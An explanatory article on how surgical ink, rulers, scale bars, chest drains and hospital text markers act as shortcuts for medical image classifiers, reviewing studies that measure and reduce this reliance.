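# Localized spurious features in medical imaging: skin markings, medical devices and text markers

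## How do markings, devices and text in medical images come to mislead a classifier?

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a picture, such as a chest radiograph or a close-up of a mole, and returns a score for a diagnosis. Developers build most classifiers by machine learning. They collect thousands of images with known diagnoses and use an algorithm to find visual patterns that separate the ill from the healthy. Medical images also show things that are not anatomy or disease, which are usually called artifacts. Dermatologists draw on skin with surgical ink and lay rulers beside moles, radiographs show tubes and pacemakers, and radiographers leave letters and tags in the corners of images.

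An artifact becomes a problem when it appears more often with one diagnosis than with another. It is then a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the diagnosis in the training data but is not evidence of the disease, so the correlation may not hold in other data. Ink, drains and printed letters are localized spurious features because each occupies a part of the image that someone could outline and, in principle, erase. In shortcut learning, a model learns to rely on a spurious feature instead of the intended evidence.

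### Training and scoring

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score from an image's pixel values using millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. During training, the network scores an image, a loss function measures how far the score is from the correct label, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. These steps are repeated many times over the whole collection of images.

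The label usually applies to the whole image. For example, the label "pneumothorax", meaning air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung, does not show where the air is. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) used two public collections, CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, which together hold more than 330,000 chest radiographs, with labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. With labels like these, a change to the classifier's weights that helps it detect a tube reduces the loss just as well as one that helps it detect the edge of a collapsed lung.

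*Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (Kooi, 2022) describes a cycle in which developers train a model on one part of the data, check it on a validation set, change the model or the data, and repeat until the result is good enough. They then measure the model's final performance on a separate test set.

Suppose a classifier gives four diseased images the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four healthy ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the clinic flags every image that scores above 0.5. Three of the four diseased images are flagged, so the sensitivity (the share of diseased cases flagged) is 75%. Three of the four healthy images are not flagged, so the specificity (the share of healthy cases left unflagged) is also 75%. Both figures depend on the cutoff, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random diseased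 case above a random healthy one. The eight images form 16 diseased-healthy pairs, and the diseased image has the higher score in 13 of them, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Chance gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

All these figures are averages over the patients in the test set. Kooi gives the example of a model with 100% sensitivity on scans from one manufacturer and 50% on scans from another. If the first manufacturer supplies 90% of the test images, the reported sensitivity is 95%. At a hospital with the proportions reversed, it would be 55% (the tutorial mistakenly prints 54%).

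### Suspicion, treatment and place

Artifacts become linked to diagnoses through the ordinary work of a clinic, and there are three main routes.

Clinicians mark lesions they already suspect. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) studies defects in *ISIC 2019*, a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images taken largely by dermoscopy, which is photography through a magnifying, specially lit lens. It reports that clinicians outline areas of interest with ink in several colors and add rulers for size reference, and that both put high-contrast, non-biological patterns into the image. The ink shows that a trained person found the lesion worth outlining, but the lesion may still be benign. A classifier that scores a lesion highly because of the ink only reproduces the clinician's suspicion and does not provide an independent opinion. At a clinic that inks every lesion or none, the ink does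 not even indicate suspicion. Other objects can be associated with harmless lesions. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) lists band-aids in ISIC 2019 as occurring only with melanocytic nevi, which are ordinary moles, so in those data a band-aid predicts a harmless lesion.

Some devices are visible in an image because the patient has already been treated. Doctors place a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall, to treat a pneumothorax or remove fluid, so anyone who sees one on a radiograph can infer that a problem has already been found and treated. *MedQA-MM* (2026), which catalogs visual shortcuts in medical question sets, lists tubes, drains and stents as cues to "treatment state". A drain is a poor sign of the disease because doctors insert it after the diagnosis and it can stay in place once the lung has re-expanded. Patients with an undiagnosed pneumothorax, for whom an automatic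 alarm would matter most, have no drain.

Markings can also reflect where and how an image was taken. Hospitals put their own tags on radiographs, and radiographers add a laterality marker, the letter L or R that shows the side of the body. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) retells the case of a pneumonia classifier that could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan. By combining this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital, the classifier made reasonably good predictions while learning little about pneumonia. The token indicates the base rate at the hospital where the patient was scanned, but it cannot separate the ill from the well within that hospital, because everyone scanned there has the same token.

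Workflow can also create the link within a single hospital. In fetal ultrasound, sonographers freeze the image once they find the right view, then add text and measurement calipers. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, point out that these annotations correlate strongly with particular anatomical views but are absent during live scanning, when a program that highlights organs would be useful.

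### An artifact scored as if it were a test

An artifact alone could help a classifier predict disease. A hypothetical artifact that appears on 60% of diseased images and 10% of healthy images has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.1 = 6, which is higher than that of many legitimate clinical signs. *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era* defines this ratio as the share of diseased patients with a given result divided by the share of well people with the same result. On the rough scale in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*, a ratio between 5 and 10 is a moderate increase in the likelihood of disease.

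Suppose 100 images in a collection of 1,000 show the disease, and the artifact appears in 60 of them and in 90 of the 900 healthy images. An image with the artifact then has a 40% chance of showing the disease (60 out of 150), compared with just under 5% for an image without it (40 out of 850).

Now let a program output 1 when the artifact is present and 0 when it is absent, and draw one diseased and one healthy image at random:

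- The diseased image has the artifact and the healthy one lacks it with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The program ranks this pair correctly.
- Both have it (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06) or both lack it (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36), so the scores tie with probability 0.42.
- Only the healthy image has it with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The program ranks this pair wrongly.

*Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) defines AUC with ties resolved at random, which amounts to counting each tie as half. The AUC is therefore 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. The general formula for any yes-or-no cue also gives (1 + 0.6 − 0.1)/2 = 0.75. The program reaches this figure without using any pixels of diseased tissue. At a hospital where the artifact appears on 10% of both diseased and healthy images, the formula gives 0.5. If local practice reversed the two percentages, it would give 0.25,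 which is worse than guessing.

A real classifier would probably combine the artifact with some signs of disease, so its score would fall less. The drop would come mainly from errors on diseased patients without the artifact and healthy patients with it.

### Why the easier cue wins

The arithmetic explains why an artifact is useful for classification. A network may rely on the artifact more than on signs of the disease, even though the disease is the better guide, largely because training favors cues that are easy to extract.

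Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, tested this with pairs of small pictures stacked one above the other. The bottom picture was the real signal, and the top one was a spurious feature that matched the label perfectly during training. The researchers ranked the picture sets by prediction depth, roughly the number of layers a network needs before its answer for an image stops changing. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, and tested it with the top half blanked out.

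| Spurious top half | Real bottom half | Easier half | Accuracy, same source | Accuracy, top half blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes or cars | Coats or dresses | Real | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| Digits 0 or 1 | Coats or dresses | Spurious | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Airplanes or cars | Japanese characters | Real | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| Digits 0 or 1 | Japanese characters | Spurious | 99.97% | 50.48% |

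With two classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy. The network effectively ignored the spurious half when it was harder than the real half, even though the spurious half predicted the label perfectly. When the spurious half was easier, the network learned almost nothing usable about the real half. The result was less clear when the spurious half contained a white patch and the real signal was simple digits. Accuracy after blanking then averaged 69% and varied widely between runs.

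Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Once the ink or the tube accounts for the labels, the remaining error is too small to drive much learning of subtler features. When the link is imperfect, more error remains. In the 60% and 10% example, four in ten diseased images still have to be recognized some other way. The stacked pictures, with their perfect link, are therefore a harsher case than most hospital data.

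A classifier can rely on a cue even when another feature predicts the label more reliably. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). In synthetic data, they held the real feature's predictivity at 90% and made a less predictive feature more available by amplifying it in the input. With enough amplification, networks relied more on the less predictive feature, and this bias grew with the number of layers.

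Their mathematical account covers a two-layer network. A linear network is equally sensitive to two features, as they define sensitivity, whatever the amplification. With ReLU units, a common nonlinear building block, the difference in sensitivity has the same sign as *a*₁²*μ*₁² − *a*₂²*μ*₂², where *a* is a feature's amplification and *μ* is how far apart it sets the two classes. The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *aμ*. By that formula, it becomes more sensitive to a feature that is right 85% of the time than to one that is right 90% of the time once the first feature's amplification is about 1.24 times the second's. The proof relies on several approximations, so the exact threshold deserves little weight, but the direction agrees with the experiments.

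Surgical ink and metal fit this description well because they are sharp-edged, uniform and far brighter or darker than the tissue around them. Hermann and colleagues also found that ResNet-18 relied more on whichever of two shapes covered more pixels, which should make it less likely to rely on a small letter in a corner. But contrast and simplicity can apparently make up for small size. When Murali and colleagues added a small white patch to images of Japanese characters, at a position that indicated the class, mean prediction depth fell from 5.25 layers to 1.06. The resulting network scored about 8% on the original characters, compared with about 98% for a network trained without the patch and 10% for guessing among the ten classes.

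### Why the test set does not catch it

Developers commonly split one collection of images at random into training and test sets. The ink, drains and tags then appear in both sets in the same proportions, so an artifact learned in training also raises the network's test score. Random splitting therefore doesn't guard against shortcuts, although it does guard well against overfitting, in which a model memorizes incidental details of its training images and then fails on new ones.

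Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A simple network scored very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned to classify by location. A rule based on shape or on the number of white pixels would have scored equally well on the first test, so no number of additional pictures with that layout could have shown which rule the network had learned.

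Testing on data from other sites can reveal shortcuts, but it is still uncommon. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images, and could confirm independent external validation in only 173 (24.5%). External data reveal a shortcut only if the spurious feature no longer predicts the diagnosis at the new site. A hospital tag will usually stop being predictive at another hospital, but a chest drain may still predict pneumothorax because doctors elsewhere also treat it with drains.

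### Correlation and reliance

An artifact that correlates with the diagnosis in a dataset doesn't necessarily mislead every model trained on it. Counting images is enough to establish that band-aids occur only with harmless moles in ISIC 2019. Researchers can also check whether a network's internal features contain enough information to tell whether a ruler is present. If they do, the network has encoded the ruler, but its diagnosis may not depend on it. To establish that a model relies on an artifact, researchers must show that its output changes when they add the artifact, remove it, or break its link with the diagnosis. The airplanes and cars in the stacked pictures matched the label perfectly, but the model barely relied on them, since blanking them reduced its performance by less than one percentage point.

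To show that a model relies on a cue, researchers need to change that cue, or at least test the model on cases in which the cues disagree. Lin and colleagues trained a network to outline organs in fetal ultrasound, then ran it on the same test images with and without the sonographers' text and calipers. With the annotations present, overlap with a doctor's outline, on a scale where 100 is perfect, fell from 77.0 to 70.9 for the fetal head and from 93.8 to 91.8 for the femur. Digital erasing could itself disturb an image, so they also compared the network's output on frozen images from 110 recorded examinations before and after the sonographer annotated them. Average agreement between the two outputs was only 82 to 95, depending on the body part, even though the anatomy was identical.

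Some reliance on an artifact can be statistically correct. If the artifact and the disease occur together where the model will be used, a classifier that ignores the artifact loses useful information. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure shortcut bias as a model's reliance minus the reliance of an optimal classifier for the same data, and count only the excess as a fault. This standard seems too lenient for medical use. It assumes that the correlation will hold, but a change of clinic or of habit can remove it. It also doesn't count it as a fault when a model recovers facts that the staff supplied, such as which mole they were worried about or which patient already has a drain.

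## What makes a spurious feature region-level rather than global?

Testing whether a model relies on an artifact by adding or removing it is much easier if the artifact has an outline. A spurious feature can therefore be treated as region-level if someone can outline a part of the image whose erasure removes the cue and leaves the diagnostic evidence. A ruler lying on healthy skin beside a mole is region-level because an editor can trace it and fill the area with skin texture without altering the mole. Scanner noise is global because it affects every pixel, so erasing it would mean erasing the whole image, including the diagnostic evidence.

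*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* similarly distinguishes well-localized objects, such as band-aids and rulers, from non-localizable artifacts, such as slight shifts in color or brightness caused by different scanners. In one experiment, the researchers planted a shortcut by brightening chest radiographs of patients with enlarged hearts. They left one correction method out of that test because it needs a mask, and no mask can isolate brightness.

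The erasure test is a little stricter because it also requires the evidence to survive. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* treats loss of evidence as a separate complication, and warns that masking an artifact can remove important information that overlaps with it. In practice, the two issues seem to belong together, since an outline of an artifact doesn't help much if the artifact can't be erased without damaging the diagnosis.

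### Cases that strain the test

Whether surgical ink counts as region-level can change from one image to the next. A ring drawn around a mole counts. But ink that runs across the mole hides pigment that a dermatologist would want to see. Software that paints skin over this ink fills the area with invented detail, so some of the evidence is lost along with the cue.

Dark corners appear in dermoscopy when the circular edge of the lens blocks light at the margins of the frame. They are easy to outline and often lie well away from the lesion, but it isn't obvious what to replace them with. Painting them black changes nothing, and cropping works only if the lesion sits well inside the circle. It is also easy to misjudge which part of the artifact matters. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* inserted a microscope-like black circle into melanoma images and compared the area its networks responded to with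 the painted area. The overlap was consistently low because the networks responded mainly to the border of the circle. An edit that lightened the corners but kept a sharp circular edge might therefore leave the cue in place.

Crudely erasing a localized spurious feature can replace it with another. If an editor covers every ruler with a gray box, and rulers are more common beside malignant moles, the gray box has the same link to the diagnosis as the ruler did.

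Hair often crosses the whole field, so a rectangle that contains all of it also contains the lesion. But because strands are thin, an outline that follows each one excludes most of the skin. Sparse hair outlined this way is region-level, but a dense mat over the mole is not. In one melanoma network, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* identified internal units that responded to white hair and others that responded to a bluish tint. Unlike hair, a tint over the whole picture has no edges to trace.

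Patient position is a global spurious feature rather than a region-level one. If radiographers image the sickest patients lying down, posture becomes correlated with severe illness, and it changes how the heart, ribs and diaphragm appear on the film. A radiologist could recognize the posture at a glance, but there is no object to erase because the cue is how the anatomy is arranged.

Suppose a hospital prints its L and R markers in a distinctive typeface. The marker easily passes the test for a region-level cue, since it sits in a corner and covers no lung. Erasing it removes the typeface, but the network may still be able to identify the hospital from its scanner's contrast or noise. The test applies to each cue separately, because one fact about a patient, such as where they were scanned, can leave both region-level and global cues in the same image.

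In a real example of this, Hill, Koback and Schilling (*The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, 2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks were surprisingly accurate, even though knees can't reveal either. According to *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account by Dartmouth Health, the hospital system that led the study, the networks used differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers. Removing these influences helped only marginally, because the networks learned other patterns instead. So erasing a marker can show whether a trained classifier relies on it, but a classifier retrained on the erased images may identify the hospital from other patterns.

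### Cues that move and cues that nobody can see

A person can outline a cue only if they can see it. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't do this reliably, so they can't outline the cue the networks use. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called OSCAR for finding where such a cue lies. OSCAR compares three networks: the one under audit, one that learned the same diagnosis from data in which sex and diagnosis are roughly uncorrelated, and one that predicts sex.

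For each network and image, the method computes an attribution map, a heat map that estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the output. It divides the map into regions, ranks them by importance, and combines the ranks over the whole test set. It then subtracts the part of the audited network's ranking that the balanced network's ranking explains, does the same for the sex network, and correlates what remains. A positive correlation means the audited network and the sex network favor similar regions for reasons the diagnosis alone doesn't account for.

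This correlation is the sum of *z*ᵢ*z*ᵢ′ over all regions, divided by *R* − 1, where *R* is the number of regions and *z*ᵢ and *z*ᵢ′ are the two standardized remainders for region *i*. The cue looks localized when a few regions contribute most of the sum, and diffuse when many regions each contribute a little. Achara and colleagues report that their measures can distinguish localized from diffuse shortcuts in experiments on face photographs, chest radiographs and brain scans. They describe the evidence as correlational, though they also weakened the regions the method identified and found that this reduced the performance gap between groups.

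Combining ranks over a test set can make a cue look diffuse if it lies in a different place in each image. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore compute a map for each image and then group similar maps. Across five datasets, including CheXpert and ISIC 2019, they found that a single dataset can contain several distinct spatial patterns with different error rates.

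*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* reports the same problem with rulers. Grouping melanoma images by their heat maps put images with the black microscope circle together but scattered images with rulers across the groups. The ruler images formed a group only when the researchers compared how much each unit inside the network contributed to the prediction. So a cue can be region-level in every image even though its location varies across the dataset.

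### Planting squares and noise

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, tested whether networks treat localized and diffuse cues differently by planting both kinds. They used two tasks: telling pneumothorax from normal findings in 2,914 training radiographs from CheXpert, and telling malignant from benign lesions in 1,120 training images from ISIC 2017. In the main experiments they added one of three cues to the training images:

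- **Noise:** a random value between 0 and 0.15 at every pixel, to imitate the effects of scanners and imaging protocols.
- **Fixed square:** a small square in the same place each time.
- **Random square:** a small square whose place varies. Both kinds of square imitate localized artifacts such as hospital tags and treatment devices.

The cue was correlated with disease in the training images. Boland and colleagues varied the strength of this correlation, which they called the prevalence, with 100% meaning a perfect match. In the test images, the cue was equally common among ill and healthy patients.

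Boland and colleagues first used classification probes to examine a ResNet-18 trained at 100% prevalence. A probe is a simple classifier that averages one layer's output over the image and predicts the diagnosis from the result. They trained the probes after the network had finished training, measured how far each probe's score lay from 0.5, the point of complete uncertainty, and compared the results with probes on a network trained without any planted cue. The probes were already extremely overconfident at the earliest layers when the cue was noise, but most of the overconfidence appeared only at later layers when the cue was a square. Boland and colleagues suggest that noise consists of low-level patterns that a network can separate with very little processing, while a square takes more.

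This ordering probably doesn't hold for all localized cues. The white patch in Murali and colleagues' images was as localized as any square, yet it brought prediction depth down to about one layer. Their images were simpler and their measure was different, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that depth depends on how hard the cue is to extract and only indirectly on how much of the image it covers. The probes also show only what information each layer makes available, so Boland and colleagues needed a different measurement to find out whether the cue changed the diagnosis.

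### The gap in sensitivity

They used the gap in true positive rate, or sensitivity. Some diseased test images contain the cue, consistent with the link between cue and disease in the training data, while others lack it. The gap is the absolute difference in sensitivity between these two groups. A network that ignores a harmless cue should have a gap near 0, and one that flags disease only where it finds the cue has a gap of 1.

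The table gives the gaps for pneumothorax at 95% prevalence. The brackets show sensitivity on diseased images with the cue, then without it. Each figure is a mean over five runs, so some gaps differ slightly from the difference between the two sensitivities.

| Training | Noise | Fixed square | Random square |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted cue | 0.13 (94.2%, 81.1%) | 0.02 (80.4%, 81.1%) | 0.02 (82.2%, 81.1%) |
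| Ordinary training | 0.94 (99.5%, 5.5%) | 0.91 (99.3%, 8.1%) | 0.79 (97.3%, 18.2%) |
| Cutout | 0.95 (99.7%, 4.7%) | 0.91 (98.7%, 7.4%) | 0.64 (95.9%, 33.0%) |
| CutMix | 0.98 (99.9%, 2.5%) | 0.33 (90.8%, 58.3%) | 0.14 (84.5%, 70.9%) |
| Distillation | 0.37 (93.5%, 56.3%) | 0.09 (86.2%, 77.3%) | 0.05 (81.0%, 77.5%) |

After ordinary training, the network missed more than nine in ten cases of pneumothorax that lacked the noise or the fixed square. The gap was almost as large for the fixed square as for noise, so confining the feature to a small region didn't make it much safer. Varying the square's position reduced the gap somewhat, and reduced it more when the square was less strongly linked to pneumothorax. At 75% prevalence, the gaps were 0.45 for noise, 0.39 for the fixed square and 0.20 for the randomly placed square.

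These cues also differ in whether a person would notice them. Someone looking through the training images would probably spot the squares but could easily miss the noise, which Boland and colleagues exaggerated in their own illustration so that readers could see it. However, a cue's visibility is separate from its extent. A bluish tint is global and visible, while a cue to a patient's sex might be confined to one region and a radiologist might still miss it.

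One weakness of the gap as a measure of reliance is that it counts only diseased images, so a network that flags every patient gets a perfect gap of 0. The AUC guards against this. At 95% prevalence, the AUC was 0.58 to 0.60 after ordinary training, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 for the network trained without a planted cue.

The other weakness is that noise damages the image as well as marking it, so some of any noise gap may come from that damage. Even the network trained without planted cues had a noise gap of 0.13 on radiographs and 0.41 on skin images, where it flagged 86% of clean malignant lesions but only 45% of noisy ones. The squares do little such damage, so their gaps are easier to interpret as reliance on the cue.

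### Why CutMix works on squares and not on noise

The clearest difference between localized and diffuse cues appears once developers try to break the link. Augmentation, meaning random alterations to the training images, is a common way to do this. CutMix is an augmentation method that combines two training images:

1. Software takes one training image and picks another at random.
2. It picks a random rectangle.
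3. It copies the contents of that rectangle from the other image into the same place in the original.
4. It mixes the two labels in proportion to area. If 30% of a diseased image now comes from a healthy one, the label changes from 1 to 0.7.

If noise covers every diseased image and no healthy one, then after the step above it covers 70% of the combined picture, and the label is 0.7. The noisy share equals the label whatever the size of the rectangle, so CutMix leaves the shortcut intact. A small square usually survives whole or disappears, so its presence no longer determines the label. A rectangle from a diseased image sometimes even brings a square into a picture that is mostly healthy. Boland and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their results. CutMix did not reduce the gap for noise, but it reduced the gap from 0.91 to 0.33 for the fixed square and from 0.79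 to 0.14 for the random one. Skin images followed the same pattern, with gaps of 0.92, 0.31 and 0.13.

Cutout, which blanks out a random part of the image without replacing it, was much less effective. It sometimes hides a square on a diseased image but never adds one to a healthy image, so a square is still a nearly certain sign of disease.

Rotating skin images by up to 15 degrees and flipping them horizontally reduced the gap for the fixed square from 0.86 to 0.21, but only from 0.70 to 0.55 for the random square. In radiographs, the fixed-square gap fell from 0.91 to 0.78 and the random-square gap hardly changed. This pattern is consistent with rotation and flipping mainly disrupting cues that depend on an exact position.

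In augmentation, a random rectangle can cover the disease as easily as the artifact. Boland and colleagues raise this concern for medical images, where signs of disease are often subtle and confined to a small area. A small gap also doesn't guarantee a good classifier. At 100% prevalence with random squares, CutMix reached an AUC of 0.78 on the skin test set containing squares, but only 0.53, close to chance, on a second collection of 138 skin images. The network trained without a planted cue scored 0.68 on that second collection. The exact figures for the second collection are uncertain because it is so small.

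### Distillation, layer by layer

Boland and colleagues' own remedy acts on the layers of the network instead of on the images. In knowledge distillation, one network (the student) learns partly by matching the outputs of another (the teacher). Their version works as follows:

1. The researchers set aside 20% of the original training images, with the classes balanced and no planted cue, and train the teacher on them.
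2. They freeze the teacher and train probes on its intermediate layers to give the diagnosis.
3. They train the student on the remaining images, which contain the cue. The student's loss is the ordinary classification loss plus a penalty for every layer at which its probe disagrees with the teacher's probe on the same image. A further penalty applies to the final outputs.
4. After each pass through the data, they freeze the student briefly and retrain its probes, so that the probes keep up with the changing layers.

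The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when they agree. The paper's total loss is *L* = *λ*₁*L*_CE + *λ*₂*L*_KD, where *L*_CE is the classification loss, *L*_KD is the sum of the penalties, and both weights are 1. If noise makes the student's early layers very confident while the teacher's are still uncertain, the penalty is large, and it shrinks only if the student's early layers become somewhat less confident.

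Comparing intermediate layers was essential. At 100% prevalence in radiographs, matching only the final outputs left gaps of 0.83 for noise, 0.66 for the fixed square and 0.42 for the random one. Adding penalties at five intermediate layers reduced the gaps to 0.38, 0.08 and 0.03.

Distillation handled every cue well except noise in radiographs. Boland and colleagues suspect that noise destroys useful texture in these images. Lost texture is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the network trained without any cue had a gap of 0.13 on the same images, while the student's gap was 0.37 at 95% prevalence. In skin images, the student's gap for noise was only 0.08.

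The method also needs clean images for the teacher. These are easy to supply when researchers have planted the cue themselves, while a hospital would have to find them. It might not need many, because a teacher trained on 56 skin images still reduced the gap substantially. But the student's results were noticeably worse when a simple cue, either noise or a fixed square, appeared in just 5% of the teacher's diseased images. A random square did little harm even at 15%.

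### How far painted squares resemble drains and ink

When researchers add an artificial square to images, they choose which images receive it, so within the diseased group the square is unrelated to how severe or visible the disease is. If sensitivity falls when the square is missing, its absence is the likely cause. This inference is less secure for real drains, because patients with a drain may have had a larger pneumothorax than patients without one. A classifier might therefore miss more cases in the undrained group even if it ignored drains completely. Ink has the same problem, because clinicians put it on lesions that already look suspicious.

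The main experiments also used validation images in which the cue was balanced to decide when to stop training, which developers who don't know about a shortcut can't arrange. Boland and colleagues removed this advantage in a test on synthetic brain scans, where the planted cue was a subtle change in brain shape that went with the disease at 65% prevalence in every part of the data. Distillation reduced the gap significantly but did not close it. A localized change like this one may be impossible to erase, since painting over it would remove brain tissue.

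Shape and position limit the comparison further. A fixed square is a fair substitute for a hospital tag printed in the same corner of every film, and a randomly placed square is a fair substitute for a loose sticker. A chest drain is long and thin and runs through the part of the image where the air would be. A CutMix rectangle that would remove a whole square will often leave part of a drain visible, so the gaps of 0.33 and 0.14 are probably optimistic for drains. Ink drawn around a mole appears wherever the mole does, and a rectangle large enough to cover the ink will usually cover the mole too.

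## What do ink, rulers and patches do to skin cancer classifiers?

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) used real ink instead of painted squares to test a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The classifier was a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images, trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic pictures. The researchers photographed 107 benign nevi (ordinary moles) and 23 melanomas, each once without ink and once with marks from a gentian violet surgical pen. They then cropped the marked images by hand to remove the ink.

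| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Melanomas flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are melanoma | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 56% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 28% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 88% | 0.993 |

The counts follow from the reported percentages. With ink on the skin, the network flagged one more melanoma and 41 more harmless moles.

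### What the pairing isolates

Clinicians ink lesions that already look suspicious, so higher scores for inked lesions in an ordinary collection could reflect the lesions themselves. Winkler and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing photographs of the same lesion with and without ink. The diagnosis, patient and pigment were the same in both, so the ink is by far the most likely cause of the extra positive classifications. The photographs could still differ slightly in framing or light, but those differences should raise scores about as often as they lower them.

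The AUC fell much less than the specificity. The 23 melanomas and 107 nevi form 2,461 pairs of one melanoma and one nevus, and the network ranked about 76 pairs wrongly without ink and about 192 with it. The ink raised scores generally, so most melanomas still ranked above most nevi, but many nevi now exceeded the unchanged cutoff. A clinic that inked every lesion could recover some of the lost specificity by raising the cutoff. That wouldn't work well in a clinic that inks only some lesions, because an inked nevus can outscore an unmarked melanoma. The AUC for the marked set doesn't include such pairs, because every lesion in that set has ink.

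Cropping out the ink reduced false alarms to 3, well below the 17 in the unmarked images, so the removal of ink doesn't fully explain the improvement. Cropping also removes surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the network's input, and either change could have helped.

With only 23 melanomas, the study provides little evidence about sensitivity. The difference between 95.7% and 100% is a single lesion, and the 95% confidence interval for the marked images runs from 85.7% to 100%. Sensitivity also had almost no room to rise, since 22 melanomas were already above the cutoff without ink. The drop in specificity for nevi is a much firmer result, with intervals of 76.0% to 89.8% without ink and 36.7% to 55.2% with it. Boland and colleagues used the gap in sensitivity to measure the effect of their painted squares, but that gap would have been only 0.04 here and would have missed the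 drop in specificity.

The study is less conclusive about why the network responds to ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest that inked melanomas may have predominated in the training images, and their attribution maps linked the blue marks to the false alarms. But they didn't test this explanation by retraining the network without inked images.

### Six scale bars

The group later ran a similar test on the scale bars that some dermoscopy equipment adds to its images. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images. They again used images of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, and digitally added six bars from different manufacturers, one at a time. With the control set, this made 910 images. Adding the bars by software gave an even cleaner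 comparison than inking the skin, because it needed no second photograph.

Without a bar, the network's sensitivity was 87.0%, its specificity 87.9% and its AUC 0.953. Four of the six bars cut specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, raising false alarms from 13 to at least 60 of the 107 nevi. With the worst bar, the network flagged all 107. Sensitivity stayed between 87% and 95.7% with every bar, so the network missed at least one melanoma each time.

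Two bars also significantly reduced the AUC, to 0.848 and 0.520, the second barely better than chance. At least two others therefore reduced specificity without a significant loss of AUC, much as the ink had. The remaining two bars had no significant effect on specificity.

Because the bars differed in their effects, a developer who treated "rulers" as a single category and tested only one of the two harmless designs would have concluded that scale bars don't affect the network. The network may have reacted to designs that were rare or absent in its training images, so the results don't show that it had learned to associate bars with melanoma.

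### Colored patches and missed cancers

Ink and scale bars mostly caused false alarms, but an artifact that occurs with harmless lesions can make a classifier miss a cancer. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) studied elliptical colored patches in images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. They describe the patches as color calibration charts, though they are probably what *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* calls band-aids. Patches appeared in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images they downloaded and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

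They trained the final layers of VGG16, an older pretrained image network, on 80% of these images. They then removed patches from test images by inpainting, in which software fills a selected area with plausible skin. They also copied patches from benign images into malignant test images, discarding cases in which the patch covered part of the lesion. The classifier labeled an image malignant when its score was at least 0.4.

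- **Patches removed from benign images:** specificity fell from 0.999 to 0.788. Nearly all the scores (99.7%) moved toward malignant, but only about a fifth of the images crossed the cutoff.
- **Patches added to malignant images:** sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191. Of the 361 cancers tested, the network recognized about 320 before the change and 69 after it.

Nauta and colleagues report that the network then missed 69.5% of the cancers it had initially recognized, but their sensitivities imply about 78%. The number of cancers recognized fell by about 251, which is 69.5% of all the cancers tested.

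Removing patches probably harmed performance less than adding them because patches tend to accompany moles that are clearly benign. Nauta and colleagues noticed that specificity was higher for these images than for other benign ones even after inpainting removed the patches, so the network could classify these easy moles without them. When a patch was added to a melanoma, it conflicted with the evidence from the lesion, and the network usually classified the image as benign.

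Editing an image can itself disturb a network, so the researchers checked for this. When they inpainted random areas of images without patches, sensitivity fell only from 0.902 to 0.870. When they inpainted the exact area that each added patch had covered in a malignant image, the large drops in score did not appear, so the patches had caused those drops rather than the loss of the skin beneath them.

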